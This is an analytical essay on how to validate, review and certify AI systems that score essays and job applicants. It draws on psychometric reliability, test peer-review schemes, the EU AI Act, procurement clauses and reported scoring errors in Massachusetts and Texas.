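AI researchers have recently begun to ask an old question in testing about their own benchmarks, whether they measure what they are supposed to. In *Measuring what Matters* (2025), Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 benchmarks for language models. Only 16% of the papers used statistical tests to compare models, and just over half offered evidence that their benchmark was valid. This matters to the college if a vendor cites a model's high "reasoning" score as grounds for trusting its judgement of students' arguments. The benchmark may not measure reasoning very well, and marking an argument is a different skill from producing one.

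In a 2025 paper, Wallach and colleagues treat the evaluation of generative AI as a problem of social science measurement. They distinguish between a broad concept, the specific definition researchers adopt, the instrument they build and the scores it produces. An employer could use these steps to question a résumé screener's "match" score. The vendor may have an instrument and scores but no definition of "match", and without one nobody can say whether the scores are wrong.

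One of the most detailed attempts to validate an AI scorer with psychometric methods shows how far statistics alone can go. Doleh, Somers and Chinnam (2026), in *Construct Validity of AI-Administered Cognitive Assessment*, had a language model rate other models' answers on nine qualities, with six marks from 1 to 5 for each quality. They measured how well the six marks went together with Cronbach's alpha, a common index of internal consistency. When the marks have equal variances, it is

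α = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

where k is the number of marks and r is their average correlation with one another.

In an early version, alpha for "complexity handling" was .008, so the six marks were practically unrelated and their average meant very little. After several rounds of revision, alpha was at least .77 for each of the nine qualities. An interview scorer that averages six marks for "customer focus" needs the same check.

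But a high alpha can come from the wrong source. If six marks correlate at .50 on average, alpha is 6 × .50/(1 + 5 × .50), or .86. The formula gives the same result whether the marks correlate because they reflect one ability or because the model formed a general impression and repeated it six times. Doleh and colleagues found a similar problem. Their marks for "tool execution" had an acceptable alpha of .76 in the early version, but the scorer gave low marks to answers that hadn't used tools even when no tools were available. An interview scorer could likewise mark an applicant down for never mentioning teamwork when no question gave them a reason to.

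The study is about answers written by AI, so it provides no direct evidence about scoring people. It does show that ordinary psychometric checks can find faults in a language model's scoring, and that someone still has to compare the scores with the definition of the construct.

### The evaluators' defence

People who publish these evaluations could fairly say that they never promised a full validity argument. Their best excuse is that they lack outcome data. If a score's true correlation with job performance is .24, the average in the HireVue study, an employer would need scores and performance ratings for about 134 people to have an 80% chance of detecting it. An employer that hires 20 people a year would wait almost seven years, so it can't reasonably run this study alone. A vendor with fifty such customers doesn't have this excuse, because it could collect the data in a few months of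 hiring and a year of follow-up.

Rapid model releases make the problem worse, because a model may be retired before anyone knows how its choices turned out. But a vendor that keeps the original answers can have the new model score them and compare those scores with the outcomes when they arrive. Rescoring is cheap, as Sunkavalli's $460 study showed. A vendor can therefore be excused for lacking outcome evidence in the first year or so after a product appears, but not for discarding the answers it would need to gather that evidence later.

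Confidentiality is a good reason not to publish applicants' résumés or a test's future questions, but the study can still be done, because a reviewer can examine private data under a confidentiality agreement. Confidentiality also doesn't explain missing perturbation tests, since Castleman and colleagues built their résumé pairs from public job descriptions, without any private hiring records.

Cost is the weakest excuse for leaving these links untested. Changing one thing in an essay and scoring it again costs very little, and having 150 students write three essays each is a modest expense for a college that will use the scores for years. Group comparisons are harder, because many employers don't know applicants' backgrounds and some groups are small. Small numbers can excuse a wide margin of error for those groups, but evaluators can still compare scores on paired versions of the same answer.

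Employers often haven't validated their recruiters either, and unstructured interviews predict performance poorly. This is a reason to compare the AI with the recruiters, and perhaps to use the AI if it does better, but it isn't evidence that either is valid.

### Which gaps weaken the claim most

For a claim that a score justifies placing, hiring or rejecting someone, the missing evidence matters in roughly this order:

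1. Performance outside the test. Without it, nobody knows whether the scores have anything to do with the work the decision is about. A good result here would also give some support to the earlier inferences, because scores that were mostly noise couldn't predict much.
2. Effects of the decision. For the college this gap is almost as serious as the first, since accurate scores could still send students to a course that sets them back. It matters less to an employer whose only claim is that it hires better workers.
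3. What drives the score. High agreement and even good prediction can hide a grader's reliance on length or stock phrases, and neither may last once students learn what it rewards.
4. Matched comparisons between groups. If these are missing, the claim may hold for most people and fail for one group. An impact ratio can't fill this gap.
5. Consistency across tasks. Scores from a single task probably contain a lot of error, but most of it is luck and doesn't fall on the same people every time. A second task reduces it even before anyone has measured it.
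6. Agreement with trained raters on the buyer's own cases. A vendor's figure from elsewhere gives at least a rough idea of what to expect, and the college could replace it with its own in a few weeks.

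## Reviewing the evidence and granting, limiting or withdrawing a certificate

Once the college has gathered what evidence it can, somebody else has to decide whether it is enough. Education departments and psychologists' associations have made decisions like this about tests for decades, and a reviewer of AI judges can borrow much of their method. (All figures for the college in this section are invented.)

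### Federal peer review of state tests

US federal law requires states to test pupils in reading and mathematics every year from grade 3 to grade 8, and again in high school. It also requires the federal government to have experts check the quality of those tests. The U.S. Department of Education (2018) explains this process, called peer review, in a guide for states.

A state submits evidence on a list of "critical elements". Four concern validity: the test's content, the thinking it requires, its internal structure and how its scores relate to other measures. These match four of the five sources of evidence in the Standards. The fifth, consequences, has no element of its own, so a college that copied the list wouldn't have to show that its preparatory course helps anyone. Otherwise the list covers much of what the college needs. States report the measurement error at each cut score and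 how consistently the test sorts pupils into levels. The guide's examples of evidence include DIF analyses and success in credit-bearing college courses.

The guide also covers machine scoring of written answers. A state should describe how the scoring engine was developed, validated and monitored, and show that its scores are comparable to human scores, for instance with agreement rates for different groups of pupils. The guide's examples of evidence don't include editing answers to see what changes the score, so an engine that relied on the length of an answer could probably pass if it agreed with human raters.

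The Department usually appoints three reviewers, screens them for conflicts of interest and keeps their names secret. Each reads the evidence alone before they discuss it. They don't have to agree, and an assistant secretary makes the decision. WestEd's *CSAI Update Peer Review Report* (2019) describes four possible verdicts: a test meets, substantially meets, partially meets or does not meet the requirements.

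The U.S. Department of Education judges a state's tests separately. In a letter to South Dakota, it found that the state's general reading and mathematics tests met the requirements, but that its alternate tests only substantially met them. When two New Hampshire tests of English proficiency partially met the requirements, the U.S. Department of Education (2020) gave the state 30 days to submit a plan for supplying the missing evidence. After a similar verdict on Connecticut's science tests, the department put a condition on one of the state's federal grants.

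The main weakness for AI scoring is that a state normally submits a new test for review about six months after first using it, so one year's pupils get scores from a test that nobody has reviewed. A later change needs a new review if it clearly changes what the scores mean. Moving from paper to computers needs one, but training human scorers online instead of in person doesn't. The guide gives no example of a state replacing human scorers with a machine, so the state and the Department have to work out whether that needs a new review.

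The guidance may soon change. According to NCME's *Share Your Perspective on Assessment Peer Review* (2026), the Council of Chief State School Officers, which represents state education leaders, has been drafting recommendations for an update and discussing the issues with the Department. NCME scheduled a November 6 session for members to comment. No draft seems to be public yet, so it is unclear whether the update will cover AI in more detail.

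### EFPA, COTAN and Buros

In Europe, psychologists' associations review commercial tests. The European Federation of Psychologists' Associations (EFPA) publishes a review model that national associations can use. In the 2013 version, reviewers rate each aspect of a test, such as its reliability, from inadequate to excellent, or record that information is missing. EFPA cannot stop anyone from selling a test with poor ratings.

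The Dutch committee on tests, COTAN, has stricter rules that are useful here. It rates a test as insufficient, sufficient or good on each of seven criteria. A test that fails a key question is rated insufficient on that criterion, however well it does on the other questions. A test used for important decisions about individuals needs a reliability of at least .80 to be sufficient and .90 to be good. The college's single essay, scored once, has a reliability of about .50, which is below both limits.

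COTAN can't ban a test either, but a poor rating can rule a test out where a Dutch public body or insurer accepts only tests with adequate ratings. COTAN also flags norms (the tables that compare a person's score with other people's) as outdated after 15 years. That period is sensible for a paper test but too long for a language model, which may be replaced within months.

The Buros Center for Testing at the University of Nebraska has published reviews of commercial tests since 1938. Two specialists usually write separate critiques of each test, and the test receives no overall grade. Buros can decline to review a test that lacks technical documentation, but otherwise its influence depends on buyers reading the critiques.

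Nobody designed these three schemes to review language models. The EFPA model covers computer-generated reports, and a competent reviewer could criticise an AI scorer under the headings of reliability and validity. But the schemes review published tests that have manuals, so they may never review a college's combination of a hosted model, its own rubric and its own cut score.

### What the EU AI Act requires

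The European Union's AI Act covers such combinations because it classifies systems by their use. Its list of high-risk uses includes deciding admission to education, evaluating learning outcomes, assessing what level of education a person should get, and filtering or evaluating job applicants. An essay grader used for placement and a résumé screener would both normally count as high-risk. The Act exempts systems that do some minor tasks without materially influencing a decision, but not if they profile people.

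The provider of a high-risk system must manage its risks, check its data for bias, keep technical documentation and logs, design the system so that people can oversee it, and achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy. The organisation using the system must, among other things, have competent people oversee it and tell people that a high-risk system is involved in decisions about them. Public bodies must assess the effects on fundamental rights before they start using the system. Since February 2025 the Act has also banned most systems that infer emotions at work or in education, which would rule out an interview scorer that rates enthusiasm from applicants' faces.

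For education and hiring systems, the provider performs the conformity assessment itself, and no outside body has to review the evidence beforehand. The provider checks its documentation and quality management against the requirements, signs a declaration and registers the system in an EU database. It must repeat the assessment after a substantial modification and report serious incidents, generally within 15 days. National authorities can later demand the documentation, restrict the system or take it off the market, which makes the Act stronger than any of the test reviews once something has gone wrong.

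The Act doesn't set a minimum accuracy or explicitly require evidence that scores predict anything. A vendor could declare only its QWK with human raters. European standards bodies are writing technical standards that may address some of these omissions.

These duties were due to apply from August 2, 2026. The European Commission proposed a postponement in November 2025, partly because the technical standards were late. In May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed on December 2, 2027 for uses like these. A vendor should check the current consolidated text before planning around that date, in case it has changed again.

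### What a buyer can demand in the contract

A reviewer can only examine evidence that the vendor hands over, and the time to secure it is before the college signs. Rupp (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and State Assessment Contracts*, offers sample clauses for US state education departments. Most would suit a college or employer with small changes. Under them, the vendor would have to:

- keep a record of every version of each AI component, with what changed and the evidence that the new version works;
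- get written approval before any "foundational" change that materially affects scoring, including a change of training data or hosting;
- report differences between groups that exceed an agreed limit, and fix, restrict or switch off the system;
- check reliability, bias and drift at least once a year;
- report incidents that may affect scores, with their scope and suspected cause;
- keep logs that show which model version scored a disputed answer;
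- have a procedure for going back to an earlier version or withdrawing the system.

Rupp leaves the limits and most of the deadlines blank, so the college has to supply them. The college should also close a gap between two clauses. One requires approval before a foundational change, but the other lets the vendor notify the client within some number of days after "materially modifying" a component. A vendor that considered a new model an ordinary modification could switch to it before telling the college. The contract should therefore define any change of model version, instructions or settings as foundational.

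A state can demand more from a vendor than a small college can. The vendor may also rent its model from a larger company that won't promise to keep an old version running. Lorié and Dadey (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Large-Scale Assessment Programs*, say that scoring systems in real use must give the same output every time and run in secure environments under local control. That would prevent unannounced updates, but it would also exclude most of the strongest models. A more flexible rule would allow a hosted model if the vendor can name the exact version, measure how much its scores vary between runs and guarantee notice of changes. If the vendor can't meet these conditions, the system isn't stable enough to certify.

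### The file, the reviewers and their access

The application file starts with the interpretation/use argument, including who is responsible for each assumption. It then gives the exact system version, the rubric, the instructions to the model, and the evidence for each inference, with sample sizes and margins of error. The file should also list every test the applicant ran, including those that went badly, and every result from earlier versions. OpRaise tried dozens of sets of instructions, and a vendor that did the same but reported only the best result would make its grader look better than it is.

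The reviewer then compares the people in the evidence with the people the college will place. Johnson (2025), in *Responsible AI for Measurement and Learning*, advises developers to define the population a system will serve before judging whether their data represent it.

Three reviewers seem sensible, as in federal peer review: one who knows measurement, one who teaches writing and one who understands language models. None of them should have worked recently for the vendor or the college. The applicant also shouldn't choose them or pay them directly. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) supports this with an experiment run with the regulator in Gujarat, India, where factories normally hired their own pollution auditors. For a random half of the factories, the regulator assigned the auditors, paid them from a central fund and had some of their readings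 rechecked. Those auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit. The experiment changed several things at once, so it doesn't show how much of the effect came from payment alone.

The reviewers need the essays and individual scores as well as the summary statistics, under a confidentiality agreement if necessary. They also need to run the exact version of the system under review themselves. They should keep a set of essays that neither the vendor nor the college has seen, including some the reviewers have edited, and score them with the system during the review, because this test costs little and is hard to prepare for.

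Certification would be expensive if each of a vendor's fifty customers had to pay for a complete review. Federal peer review avoids some of that cost by examining shared evidence once when several states use the same test. A certifier could likewise review the vendor's evidence on scoring once, then ask each college only for the evidence that depends on its own students, courses and cut score.

### One finding for each inference

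The reviewers give each inference one of four findings: supported, supported within stated limits, untested or contradicted. The last two are separate because an applicant has to run a study if an inference is untested, but has to change the system or the claim if it is contradicted.

The reviewers must not average the findings. If they gave the college 5, 5, 4 and 1 out of 5 on the four inferences, the average would be 3.75, which looks respectable, but the 1 might mean that students do worse in the course they are sent to. In that case, excellent scoring would only make the wrong placements more consistent. The reviewers can certify no more than the weakest inference supports, which is how COTAN treats its key questions.

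Even when no inference has obviously failed, doubts about each one add up. If each of four inferences had a 90% chance of being sound, and the chances were independent, the chance that all four were sound would be only 66%. Reviewers should keep this in mind when an applicant argues that every inference is probably sound.

If a link is weak, the reviewers can refuse the certificate or limit it. A limited certificate is legitimate only if its conditions address that weakness. A condition such as "the college will monitor fairness" doesn't help a student who is in the wrong course this semester. Effective conditions usually narrow the system's use until the remaining evidence is good enough to support it, for example by leaving some decisions to people.

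### The verdict on the college's grader

After version 2.1 failed the test with corrected grammar slips, the vendor rewrote the instructions, and the college repeated its tests on version 2.2.

| Inference | Main evidence for version 2.2 | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring | Correcting grammar slips now moves 3 in 100 essays from a 3 to a 4, within the college's limit of 5. DIF against second-language students is still moderate (D-DIF of −1.21, with a 95% interval from −2.1 to −0.3) | Supported within limits |
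| Generalization | Reliability is .50 for one essay scored once, and .75 for two essays scored ten times each | Contradicted for one essay, supported within limits for two |
| Extrapolation | 80% of students with a 5 passed the credit-bearing course at the first attempt, and 65% of those with a 4. No students below 4 took it | Supported for high scores |
| Decision | Nobody has compared how similar students do in the two courses | Untested |

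The college asked for permission to place every student automatically from one essay. The reviewers have to refuse that, because one link is contradicted and another is untested. But they could grant a certificate for a smaller use, with these conditions:

1. Every student writes two essays on different questions. The grader scores each essay ten times, and the college uses the average without rounding it.
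2. Students who average 4.5 or more enter the credit-bearing course.
3. For students between 3.5 and 4.5, two teachers read both essays without seeing the grader's scores and decide the placement.
4. Students below 3.5 get a recommendation to take the preparatory course first, but can decline it. The college tells them that it doesn't yet know whether the course helps people with their scores.
5. When the two teachers disagree about a student, and the student consents, the college assigns the course at random and follows the results.
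6. The certificate covers version 2.2 and one year's intake.

The first four conditions deal with error near the cut. With one essay scored once, a student whose true average is 4.3 has about a 34% chance of scoring below 4 and being put in the wrong course. Under the conditions, the student has about a 2% chance of scoring below 3.5, and most of the time a teacher decides the placement. COTAN would still call a reliability of .75 insufficient for an important decision. A third essay would raise it to .82, but the college may reasonably prefer having teachers read the borderline cases to making everyone write for another 40 minutes.

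The moderate DIF is harder to contain. If the grader scores a second-language student's essays a quarter of a point too low, and the student has the same true average of 4.3, the chance of falling below 3.5 rises from 2% to about 9%. This is the main reason for making the preparatory course optional. To renew the certificate, the college would have to show that the whole 95% interval for D-DIF lies between −1 and 1. Even if the vendor removed the bias completely, results from 600 students would be barely precise enough to meet this requirement, so the college should plan to include more.

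Under the fifth condition, the college would start collecting the evidence that the decision inference lacks, though one year may not be enough to settle the question.

The college might not like the result. If students' averages are normally distributed around 3.5, the grader would decide placement by itself for only about 11% of students. Teachers would read the essays of another 39%, and the remaining half would get advice. The vendor could fairly reply that placement by a single teacher never had a certificate either. That is a good reason to let the college run the limited version and to test the teachers' placements in the same way. The college would also know, before placing anyone, whether the limited version saves enough work to be worth the price.

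### Do applicants collect only good news?

The most serious objection to this procedure is that the applicant writes the argument. Applicants will look for evidence that supports their case, and a well-organised argument can make weak evidence look strong.

Engineers have had the same problem with safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system such as an oil platform or aircraft is acceptably safe for a particular use. In 2006 a British Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. *The Nimrod Review* (2009), the report of the official inquiry led by Charles Haddon-Cave, found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the danger. The people who prepared it had assumed that the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown for decades, and they had left about 40% of the identified hazards open. An independent adviser was involved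 but didn't prevent these failures. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer, argued in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011) that people asked to show that a system is safe will tend to find that it is, so they should instead look for ways in which it isn't.

A college that has marked essays for years without complaints may similarly assume that its placements are fine. Kane's separate appraisal stage is meant to counter this assumption, but someone must have a reason to do it properly.

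One remedy is to appoint a challenger to try to refute the argument. This helps if the challenger has access to the system and gains nothing from a positive verdict. But someone assigned to disagree may not try very hard. In laboratory experiments by Charlan Nemeth and colleagues, published in 2001, groups came up with more original solutions when one member sincerely disagreed than when someone had been told to play devil's advocate. The college would do better to recruit a teacher of second-language students who distrusts the grader than a colleague asked to be sceptical.

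Applicants can also write down the rebuttals, and the results that would confirm them, before running the tests. There is some evidence from psychology that this works. *An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) compared ordinary papers with registered reports, which journals accept based on the study plan before anyone knows the results. The first hypothesis was supported in 96% of the ordinary papers but only 44% of the registered reports. Researchers may choose riskier hypotheses for registered reports, which could explain part of the gap, but the gap is very large. Applicants can't list rebuttals they haven't thought of, so reviewers should add some of their own and use the hidden essays to test them without warning.

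Fixed thresholds stop an applicant from deciding afterwards that a bad result was good enough. But they also encourage applicants to manipulate the result, for instance by choosing a sample that inflates the QWK or is too small to reveal DIF. Thresholds work better when they apply to the unfavourable end of the margin of error, as in the college's renewal condition, and when reviewers specify the sample.

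Of these remedies, the hidden essays and the independent payment would probably help most, because they don't depend on anyone's good intentions. None of them would help much with the decision inference, where the problem is usually that the study doesn't exist. Critics of safety cases tend to undervalue the written argument here, which lets a reviewer see that the study is missing and refuse to sign until someone does it.

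### Changes, incidents and withdrawal

The college's certificate ends after a year, but some events should trigger a review sooner. Federal peer review sorts changes into three kinds, which is a good model for deciding what each change requires. Fixing a typing error in the students' instructions is inconsequential. Adding two questions to the pool is an adjustment, and the college should ask the certifier about it. A new model version, a different cut score or a new group of students is significant, and the certificate doesn't cover the changed use until the reviewers have seen new results. For a new version, getting those results mostly means rescoring saved essays. A shift in the scores the system gives the college's fixed set of essays should also trigger a review, even if the vendor says nothing has changed.

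The number of appeals is a poor trigger for action on a certificate. *STAAR rescoring requests from Texas schools triple in one year* (Menchaca, 2026) reports that requests to rescore written answers on the state's reading tests rose from 2,758 in spring 2024 to 64,489 in spring 2026. Texas began using an automated scoring engine in December 2023. But a director at a Texas school accountability centre attributed the latest increase to districts learning about the automated scoring and the review process, so the requests don't show that scoring got worse.

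The outcomes of the appeals are also hard to interpret. Human rescorers raised more than 13,300 scores, or about one for every five requests. Of the scores they raised, a computer had originally given 58% and people had given 42%. We can't tell from this which was less accurate, because Menchaca doesn't say how many of the disputed answers each had scored. The college's random checks of undisputed placements are a better guide to accuracy.

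An incident is anything that may have given people wrong scores. The vendor should tell the college and the certifier within two working days, even if it doesn't yet know the cause, and say which essays might be affected. The certifier can then suspend the certificate while someone investigates. The certifier should withdraw the certificate if the fault invalidates an inference and the vendor can't fix it, if the vendor hid bad results or changed the model without telling anyone, or if the college ignores its conditions.

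Withdrawing a certificate doesn't undo the decisions already made. *11 Texas districts, campuses to see A-F ratings increase* (Menchaca, 2026) reports that the rescoring raised the official ratings of 11 districts and campuses, so the original scores had already affected how the state judged schools. The college should record which score led to which placement, and offer a new review to every student an incident might have affected. It also needs teachers who can still mark the essays. Without them, the college couldn't place anyone if the certificate were withdrawn in the week before classes, and the certifier would be under pressure to ignore the problem.

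### Would this have caught the errors in Massachusetts?

In 2025, AI gave wrong scores to about 1,400 of 750,000 essays on the Massachusetts state tests (MCAS). *More than 1,000 MCAS essays scored incorrectly due to AI mishap* (2025) reports that the state education department blamed a temporary technical issue. The department said the issue affected an average of one or two students in each of 145 districts, but 1,400 essays would be nearly ten per district.

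A teacher in the city of Lowell noticed in mid-July that some preliminary scores looked wrong. According to a summary of *More than 1,000 MCAS essays scored incorrectly due to AI mishap*, a Lowell administrator rescored three essays. Two were off by one and two points, and the third went from 0 to 6 out of 7. The testing contractor, Cognia, then investigated and rescored the affected essays, and the problem was resolved in early August. A newsletter from ClassCloud, an education company, says the administrator read nearly 1,000 essays and found that the AI took off points when pupils quoted the passage without quotation marks. That can't explain the score of 0, because the rubric for grades 3 to 5 in Massachusetts DESE's *Massachusetts Comprehensive Assessment System* gives up to 4 points for ideas and 3 for conventions such as punctuation, so an essay with no points for conventions could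 still get 4.

A review before the tests would almost certainly have missed a temporary fault, because the system was presumably working then. Rescoring a fixed set of essays once a term would also have missed it, unless the rescoring happened during the fault.

Rereading essays at random is more likely to find the fault, though it affected only about 1 essay in 540. People would have to reread about 1,600 essays to have a 95% chance of including at least one bad score, and one odd score among the usual disagreements wouldn't reveal a fault. If they reread 1% of all the essays, or 7,500, they would see about 14 bad scores. They would probably notice a 0 that should have been a 6, but not a score that was off by one point.

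Two cheaper checks look more promising. The contractor could put a few essays with known scores into every batch, as supervisors do with human raters. This would catch a fault that affects a whole batch, but perhaps not one that affects only scattered essays. The contractor could also have a person read every essay that gets a 0, which would have caught the Lowell essay whatever the cause. The college can use both checks from the first day.

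The step that worked was showing the scores to someone who knew the children before the results were final. The college's students are new, so nobody there knows how well they write. The college could come close by asking teachers in both courses to set a short piece of writing in the first week and report any student who seems to be in the wrong course, while there is still time to move them.
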